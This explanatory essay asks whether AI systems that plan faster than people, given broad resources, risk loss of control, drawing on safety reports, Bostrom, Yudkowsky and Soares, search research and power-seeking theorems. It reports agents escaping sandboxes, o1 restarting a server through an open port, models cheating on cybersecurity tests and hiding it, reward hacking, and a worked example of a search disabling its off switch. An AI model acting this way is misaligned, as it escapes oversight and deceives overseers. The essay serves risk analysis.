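# Whether AI systems that search possible plans faster than humans pose a loss-of-control risk when given broad digital and robotic resources

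## The argument and the terms it uses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report is a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in a study for Apollo Research that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents AI developers should report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk.

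Several arguments lead to this worry, and one of them is about speed. It holds that an AI system that searches possible plans much faster than people can, and that has broad digital and robotic resources, could act before anyone is able to stop it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can search through possible plans faster than people can.
2. Some of the plans that score well in such a search reduce human control.
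3. Broad resources, from computer accounts and money to robots, let a system carry such plans out.
4. The system can do so before people notice and stop it.

The argument needs all four. A chess program searches faster than any grandmaster but poses no risk of loss of control, because it can only move chess pieces. A system with vast resources doesn't pose that risk either if its best plans leave people in charge. And if a harmful plan takes a month to unfold and somebody notices it in the first week, people may have time to close the accounts it depends on.

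The argument requires only that a system find good plans sooner than people do, not that it examine every possible outcome. No system does that, because the number of possible sequences of actions is far too large for any computer.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gave each one a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, would give all four together 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the premises are likely to be correlated, since progress that speeds up a system's search also tends to shorten the time people have to react. Still, each premise can look quite plausible while the conclusion remains less likely than not. Refuting this argument would not rule out other routes to loss of control, including slow ones.

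### Models, agents and objectives

Today's leading AI systems are built around language models, programs that take in text and produce text in response. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), training a model starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An automated process feeds the model examples and adjusts each weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become useful. Nobody has written the resulting behaviour down as rules, and engineers can learn rather little about it by examining the weights.

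An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's affordances, the resources and tools it can actually use, from its permissions, what it is authorised to do with them. If a company connects an agent to its bank account but authorises it to pay only invoices under $500, the account is an affordance and the $500 rule is a permission.

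A plan is a sequence of actions that leads towards some outcome. Search means generating candidate plans and choosing among them by some score, and the objective is what that score measures. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, illustrates the difference between plans and objectives with the chess program Stockfish. Its objective of winning stays fixed whatever its opponent does, but it constantly changes its plans to get around obstacles. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour, meaning that a system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings.

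An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. The system can then score well in a way they didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Second, the model may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

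Developers often test capable AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In 2026, some agents got out of their sandboxes during tests.

### What counts as losing control

Whether such an escape amounts to loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets two demanding conditions. First, the system must be outside *anyone's* control, not just its operator's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an older legal paper quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), makes the same distinction. In its terms, people lose local control when those legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and general control when no human can. Second, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, so an agent that its operators shut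 down the same afternoon doesn't qualify.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control. Active loss occurs when AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for instance by disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. Passive loss occurs when society adopts AI so widely, and relies on it for decisions so heavily, that humans gradually lose control. The argument from speed is about active loss. Passive loss has no particular moment when someone must react, so reacting faster would do little to prevent it.

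Other definitions of loss of control differ in what they cover. Stix and colleagues reviewed a range of them and found none that policymakers could readily act on. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers, among much else, a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which would include many ordinary malfunctions. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* limits the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the EU's code of practice includes cases where control could be regained.

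One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees, based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and it falls below the economic threshold the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction.

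The scheme is rough, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. On the narrowest reading of "strict", the scheme also has no category for a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive, because it would last too long to count as bounded and not be deadly enough to count as strict. But the three degrees are useful for classifying reported incidents. An agent that leaves a sandbox and does a little damage before someone stops it is a deviation, though it may be evidence about worse outcomes.

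In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that almost everyone in this debate defines loss without defining control. They propose that control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with obstacles. On this view, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it because of AI systems far below superintelligence, the term for AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. AI doesn't have to gain the control that people lose, since disruption alone can be enough.

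This account helps explain how a fast system might defeat slow overseers, but it defines loss of control much more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for loss of control has long existed, which is unsurprising given their definition. This conclusion doesn't show that the potential for an irrecoverable loss exists today.

### Where the argument comes from

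In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced concerns about losing control of machines. The version of the argument about speed draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

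Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom wrote, the emulation would get through a book in seconds and need only an afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, a mind running ten thousand times faster could watch it fall for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which stretches to an hour and a quarter.)

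Thinking faster doesn't make the teacup fall faster, and a mind that has to wait for cups, lorries or chemical reactions loses much of its advantage. The reading guide mentions a partial remedy from the book, which is to make the fast mind very tiny or virtual. So speed should matter most where the actions are digital, and the kind of resources a system has matters as much as how fast it plans.

Bostrom's passage is about minds and doesn't discuss control. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page that Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, connects speed to loss of control. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) They argue that advancing AI may produce very rapid changes, and that people have less control over faster changes because they need time to notice a problem,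 understand it and choose a response. Events could eventually move so fast that human involvement becomes negligible. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

The page compares this to the stopping distance of a car. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Better brakes reduce the last term but don't change *vt*. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes come on. Off switches and the power to withdraw permissions are brakes in this sense, because they may work perfectly but still be used too late.

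AI Impacts lists four things that might speed up: the actions of AI systems relative to the human activity they replace, the development of new AI, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and the resulting changes in society. The four premises cover only the first of these. The AI Impacts argument is also broader because it doesn't require any system to be misaligned. People could lose control of a fast-moving world even if every system did what its owner asked.

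Grace, Young and Hart also object that the reasoning seems to apply to a wide range of technologies, and that it is unclear whether it picks out the dangerous ones. A more pointed objection is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, along with the risks themselves. This is a good reply, but it works only if the detection system is reliable and somebody has allowed it to act without waiting for a person.

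Eliezer Yudkowsky was blunter in an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He argued that if AI can improve itself on a timescale that seems fast to humans, strategies that rely on people reacting to and restraining AIs are unlikely to succeed in the long run. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, made speed one part of a much larger case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which AI Frontiers summarises.

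Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI models rather than engineer them, so they can select for behaviour but cannot install the drives behind it. Evolution favoured humans who liked sugar because sugar meant energy, but humans went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but has no energy. They argue that a superhuman AI would likewise end up with strange objectives and pursue them persistently. The book's example of persistence is OpenAI's model o1, which had the task of retrieving files by breaking into computer systems. When one of the servers was switched off by mistake, o1 found an open port and started the server. To affect the physical world, an AI could pay or blackmail people, hack critical infrastructure and eventually take control of robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would win a conflict with humanity, because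 it could copy itself almost instantly, work around the clock and think much faster than humans.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a figure for "much faster". It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. If the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a billion operations a second would do the work of a million spikes, 10,000 times what the neuron manages. The page presents this as a point about what physics permits. The figure doesn't measure how fast any existing model plans, let alone how fast a plan proceeds when each step has to wait for a website or a delivery.

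The book's thesis is also much stronger than the four premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disaster is the default result of building superhuman AI. The conclusion of the argument from speed is only that a system *could* act before anyone stops it, and a person can accept that while thinking the outcome unlikely.

### How far experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour.

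Even people who are worried about human extinction from AI differ widely on how likely it is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance at more than 90% unless governments soon respond with aggressive policies. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% over the next 20 years a reasonable number, and said in April 2024 that the risk was actually more than 50%. These figures come from a few prominent people and cover extinction from AI by any route, so they provide little evidence for or against the argument from speed.

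Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future AI systems will be capable of, whether they will have a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, and how people will deploy them. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement is ten months old and, given the pace of progress, may be out of date. Even if it is, the questions about propensity and deployment remain open, as does the dispute about monitoring. Someone who trusts monitoring can accept that AI systems plan faster than people, that some of their best plans would reduce human control, and that the systems have the means to carry out those plans, and still think people would notice in time.

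## How AI systems search through possible plans

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If a system can choose among *b* actions at each step and a plan has *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ possible plans. With 10 actions and 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need 10²¹ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹³ years, which is more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

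Faster computers make little difference to how long a plan can be if the search must check every possibility. With ten possible actions at each step, each extra step multiplies the number of plans by ten. If one machine can check every plan of 30 steps, a machine ten times as fast could check every plan of 31 steps in the same time, and a machine a thousand times as fast could check every plan of 33 steps. Ten actions is also a very low number, since an agent that can write any email or computer program has a practically endless choice at every step. Every useful search therefore skips almost all the possible plans, and its quality depends on which ones it skips.

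### Guided search

A guided search spends its effort on the plans that look promising. Suppose an agent has to get an online shop working again after a crash. The search might go like this:

1. Propose a few actions. The agent could restart the server, restore last night's backup or undo the latest software update.
2. Predict what each action would lead to. Restarting takes a minute, but the fault would probably come back. Restoring the backup would work but lose the day's orders.
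3. Score the predicted results, here by how long the shop stays closed and how many orders it loses.
4. Prune the options that score badly, such as the backup.
5. Repeat from the situations that remain, until some plan scores well enough or time runs out.

Pruning greatly reduces the number of plans to check. If the search keeps only two of the ten actions at each step, 30 steps give 2³⁰ plans, or about a billion. The computer that needed 3 × 10¹³ years now needs about a second. But the search may throw away the best plan. In chess, giving up a queen to force checkmate looks terrible until several moves later, so a search that prunes too early will miss it.

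The best-known example of guided search is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a single number that estimates how the game will end. The search uses the probabilities to propose moves and the estimate to score positions. It predicts the result of each move from the rules of the game, which determine exactly what position follows.

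To choose a move, AlphaZero plays through many imagined continuations of the game. At each position it picks a move that has a high probability, has led to good scores so far, and hasn't been tried very often. The last condition keeps the search from settling on one move too soon. The program never deletes a move, but it soon spends very little time on bad ones. AlphaZero is more likely to play a move the more often the search has visited it.

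The network learned this by playing games against itself, starting from random play. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

Silver and colleagues ran a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then the champion chess program, with one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match didn't compare search methods alone. Still, AlphaZero played better chess while examining almost a thousand times fewer positions, so the number of plans a system examines per second is a poor measure of how dangerous its planning might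 be.

AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions well enough to overtake Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. AlphaZero could practise on that scale only because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and determine who has won.

### How language-model agents search

Nobody can give a language-model agent the complete rules of the world it acts in, so it has to guess the results of its actions from what the model learned in training. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different answers.

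Today's leading models write out long reasoning before they answer or act. While reasoning, a model may propose a plan, work out what would happen, find a flaw and try something else, which amounts to a guided search in text. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared these reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures of capability. On three of them, performance jumped suddenly with the reasoning models and has since improved two to three times as fast as before. Epoch AI notes that developers made several other changes over the same few months, so longer reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

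Agents can also test their ideas. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and revise the code. In some fields, an automatic checker can determine whether a candidate solution works. For software, the checker may be a set of tests that the program has to pass. For mathematics, it may be Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step.

Finally, developers can run many agents at once and divide the work among them. R&D World reports that in Anthropic's Claude Science, a coordinating agent starts specialist agents for separate tasks and a reviewer agent checks their citations and calculations. A developer with enough computing power can go from ten agents to ten thousand by starting more copies, whereas a human organisation has to hire and train each new member.

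### Many tries at the same problem

The simplest way to use extra computing power is to let a model try the same problem again and again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 0.001, the chance of success on a single try is 0.1%. The chance of at least one success is about 9.5% with 100 tries, 63% with 1,000, and 99.995% with 10,000. A system that makes enough tries can therefore be almost certain to succeed at a task, even if its model rarely succeeds on a single try and is never improved.

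Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let AI models try each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solves. On a set of real software faults, coverage for one DeepSeek model rose from 15.9% with a single try to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single try. Five tries with the DeepSeek model also solved more of the faults than one try with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

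All these models are long out of date, but a test that gives a model only one attempt can still badly underestimate what that model would do with hundreds.

The formula greatly overestimates the chance of success when tries are correlated, meaning they tend to succeed or fail together. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same knowledge and the same gaps. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance per try on half of all problems of some type, and no chance on the other half because they require an idea it never comes up with. Its average chance per try is still 0.1%, but 10,000 tries would solve only about half the problems, and another million wouldn't solve the rest.

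*Large Language Monkeys* shows how large this effect can be. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try per problem and 7.1% with 10,000 tries. If it had had the same chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 tries. Models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems in 10,000 tries.

Anthropic tested several more recent models on BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions about real biological data, with five attempts at each question. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* that the models tended to solve an easier problem either on all five attempts or on none. On the hard problems, many of their successes came only once or twice in five attempts. Repetition helps most on problems like these, which a model can solve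 but not reliably.

Developers can make attempts less correlated by giving agents different instructions or models. The effect of letting agents share their findings is less certain, because they can build on each other's progress but can also all adopt the same mistake.

### Two large searches in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, a famous mathematical question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents proved that the equations can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they reached this answer about 88 hours after the first agents started work. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

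The search combined most of the methods above. OpenAI first set groups of agents to work on several famous problems. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove the opposite. It also tried easier problems, and after about 50 hours nearly 100 agents solved a related one about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution as a starting point. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later shared the most useful insights from each group with the others.

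During this work, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Averaged over 88 hours, that is around 410,000 tokens, or about three novels' worth of text, every second. No human team could write or even read that fast. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

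People decided which problems to drop and when to pool the groups' insights, so they did part of the search's pruning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Credit is also disputed. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises accusations from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before they released it.

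Anthropic ran a smaller search with less human involvement. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional software for such searches sorts sequences by features that researchers specify in advance, so it misses oddities they didn't anticipate. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would notice them.

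*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours without human input after one initial brief, in 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they worked. They narrowed the database to about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The most interesting find came from a detour, when an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting the pattern.

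The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said such an analysis might normally take weeks or months, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Credit is disputed here too. A University of Copenhagen researcher said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

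Both cases are good evidence that AI systems can now search some very large spaces much faster than people. The Navier–Stokes result is stronger evidence because a computer has checked the proof and mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the problem. But the agents were searching for a proof and a pattern in DNA, neither of which changes in response to the search. A plan to get around human control has to work even if people respond while it is under way, as they may do by changing passwords.

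### Where search breaks down

Searches fail when there is no reliable way to tell good candidates from bad ones. Brown and colleagues gave a Llama model mathematical word problems and increased the number of tries per problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The researchers then had to pick one answer per problem without knowing which was right, either by taking the most common answer or by using another model to score the answers. The share of problems for which they picked correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

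Even a small error rate in a checker can spoil a large search. In the earlier example of 10,000 tries with a 0.1% chance of success each, about ten succeed on average. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, it also passes about 100 wrong answers, and a system that picks at random among the accepted answers will be right about one time in eleven. A checker can also measure the wrong thing with perfect reliability, in which case a stronger search only leads to more reward hacking.

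The speed-up that Epoch AI found may have the same limit. It appeared in measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where checking is easy to automate, and models' judgement is weaker on tasks that are hard to score. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had little older data to compare with.

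Plans that would reduce human control probably include both steps that an AI system can test quickly and steps that it can't. An agent that tries to break into a server finds out immediately whether it succeeded, and one that tries to copy itself to another machine can check whether the copy runs. It has no such test for whether a company's directors will believe a forged report next month. The first premise is therefore much easier to defend for the technical parts of a plan than for the parts that depend on people.

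Slow feedback is a separate obstacle. With a 0.1% chance per try, a system needs about 700 tries to have an even chance of success. That takes 12 minutes at one try a second, but almost two years at one a day. Running the tries side by side saves time, but then each one needs its own equipment. In the enzyme search, the agents finished in under a day, but human scientists still had to do all the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic was still trying to find out what the enzyme system does.

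Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* likewise observes that most recent discoveries with AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Its results show that designs still need to be tested in experiments, because the share that worked ranged from 90% to zero depending on the protein they had to bind to.

A good simulator would get around slow feedback by letting a system make most of its failed attempts in simulation. Those failures also wouldn't alert anyone, whereas 700 failed attempts on a live bank account probably would. But few things outside board games and software are as easy to simulate as chess, and prediction errors build up over long plans. An agent that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time will predict all 30 steps of a plan correctly only about 4% of the time.

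### Chaos and correction

Better simulators and more computing power may never remove some of these errors. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this from chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They question the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at nearly everything, focusing on predicting the future, where one might expect its advantage to be especially large.

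A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place. To see why extra intelligence helps so little, suppose that errors grow tenfold every *τ* days, that the initial error is *δ*, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *Δ*. The forecast then lasts

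*T* = *τ* × log₁₀(*Δ*/*δ*)

days. If *τ* is three days and the initial error is a thousandth of *Δ*, the forecast lasts nine days. Measurements ten times as precise add only three days, and measurements a million times as precise add 18. The arithmetic resembles that of exhaustive search, where a computer ten times as fast gained one extra step.

No measurement is perfectly precise, and Heninger and Johnson argue that atomic-scale quantum uncertainty can make some large-scale motion unpredictable surprisingly quickly. Greater intelligence cannot overcome this limit on predicting such systems. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that a superintelligence might still predict averages and other statistics better than people can, although some chaotic systems are too irregular even for that.

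Chaos would matter for loss of control if it made people hard to predict, because an AI system would then find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

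Several readers replied in the comments that an agent doesn't need to predict everything it deals with. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they can build roofs to keep the rain out. A good pinball player can't calculate the ball's path for the next minute, but can keep it in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. Similarly, a capable agent could choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, watch what happens and adjust. One commenter added that many people manipulate others successfully without being able to predict them in detail.

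This reply is convincing about general limits on AI. An agent that checks the result after each step only needs to predict the next step fairly well and recover from mistakes, rather than get 30 predictions right in a row. People may also be far below any ceiling on prediction. One commenter imagined an AI that did the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed. It would be vastly more capable than humanity even though it couldn't forecast next month's weather.

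But correcting as it goes makes an agent more dependent on the world. Another commenter pointed out that steering a chaotic system takes repeated intervention, so an agent that loses its connection to the system also loses influence over it. Even less intelligent agents can counteract its moves if they get feedback faster.

The agent also has to see the result of its last action before it can make each correction. Thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait, just as it doesn't make Bostrom's teacup fall faster. If the wait lasts hours or days, people can use the time to check what the agent has done so far.

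## Why a search for a goal may favour plans that reduce human control

A search finds plans that score well on its objective, which may differ from what its designers want. A weak search may never find a plan for which the difference matters, but a stronger one is more likely to, and some of the plans it finds may leave people with less control.

### How a stronger search exposes mistakes

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent scores each plan by how many complaints would reach the company's database. Most plans that lower this number fix something customers complain about. But one plan in a thousand exploits a loophole, such as breaking the complaints form, and lowers the number to zero, which no legitimate plan can do. If the agent considers 10 plans at random, there is a 1% chance that at least one exploits a loophole, so the agent nearly always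 chooses a legitimate plan. The chance of finding a loophole rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and 99.995% with 10,000.

The objective is equally bad in all three cases, but a search strong enough to find rare successes can also find rare mistakes in its own score. If the company tests the agent with the 10-plan search, it will probably see nothing wrong. It may then buy more computing power and end up with a broken complaints form.

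Many errors are less harmful than this. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both are drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning score is error. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8, while the highest-scoring of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The gap between score and true value grows, but the stronger search still finds a better plan. Stronger search does harm when a few plans have wildly wrong scores, or when the highest-scoring plans do damage that the score leaves out.

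Mistakes of this kind are common in simple systems. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a program that played a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a much worse case, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks the system gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

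Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that Russell's example assumes a system with a very primitive understanding of its instructions. Designers who write an objective as a formula can easily leave out something vital, but language models already understand a good deal about what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, the model refused and gave sensible reasons.

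A model that can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it may still carry out a bad one, and its account of its own behaviour isn't always reliable. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when the testers asked.

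### Instrumental goals

Some bad plans, such as one that breaks a complaints form, are only a nuisance. The main reason to expect others to reduce human control comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in a 2012 paper, who both argued that certain intermediate aims, called instrumental goals, are useful for almost any final goal. *Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, lists the ones Bostrom proposed: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers most of the others.

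*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares these goals to fuel. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all have to stop for petrol sometimes. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

A search can favour plans that reduce human control because they are more likely to succeed, even if the agent has nothing like fear or ambition. Suppose an agent has a plan that works 90% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch the agent off before it finishes. The plan then succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. A version that begins by disabling the off switch succeeds 90% of the time. If the objective counts only success, the search will choose the second version, whatever the agent's goal is.

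An objective that also heavily penalizes disabling the switch would reverse the ranking. Uncertainty about the objective might do the same, since in a model known as the off-switch game it can give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. Whether an agent seeks power therefore depends on everything its objective includes, and critics of Omohundro and Bostrom think their argument goes wrong on this point.

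Bostrom argued that because certain things would help most agents, most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad and Gallow both object to this inference. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the argument for existential risk needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Agents could want some power without wanting that much, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

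Even the individual items on the list are open to dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the idea more rigorous by proving a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. The world is in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

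Consider an agent that can either shut down, which leads to a single end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Once it reaches an end state, it can't leave. Suppose that only the end state matters in the long run, and that the rewards of the four end states are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four require staying on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 1,000 end states, the probability would be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

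Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the rewards to be independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of them the highest reward goes to shutdown, and in the other 18 it goes to a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. In the theorem, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

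The theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that it can reach from its present state. The theorem has two conditions:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns *D*′ into part of *D*, so that *D* offers a copy of everything in *D*′ and possibly more.
- The outcomes in *D* and *D*′ share no states with the other outcomes that matter, meaning those that are best for at least one reward function.

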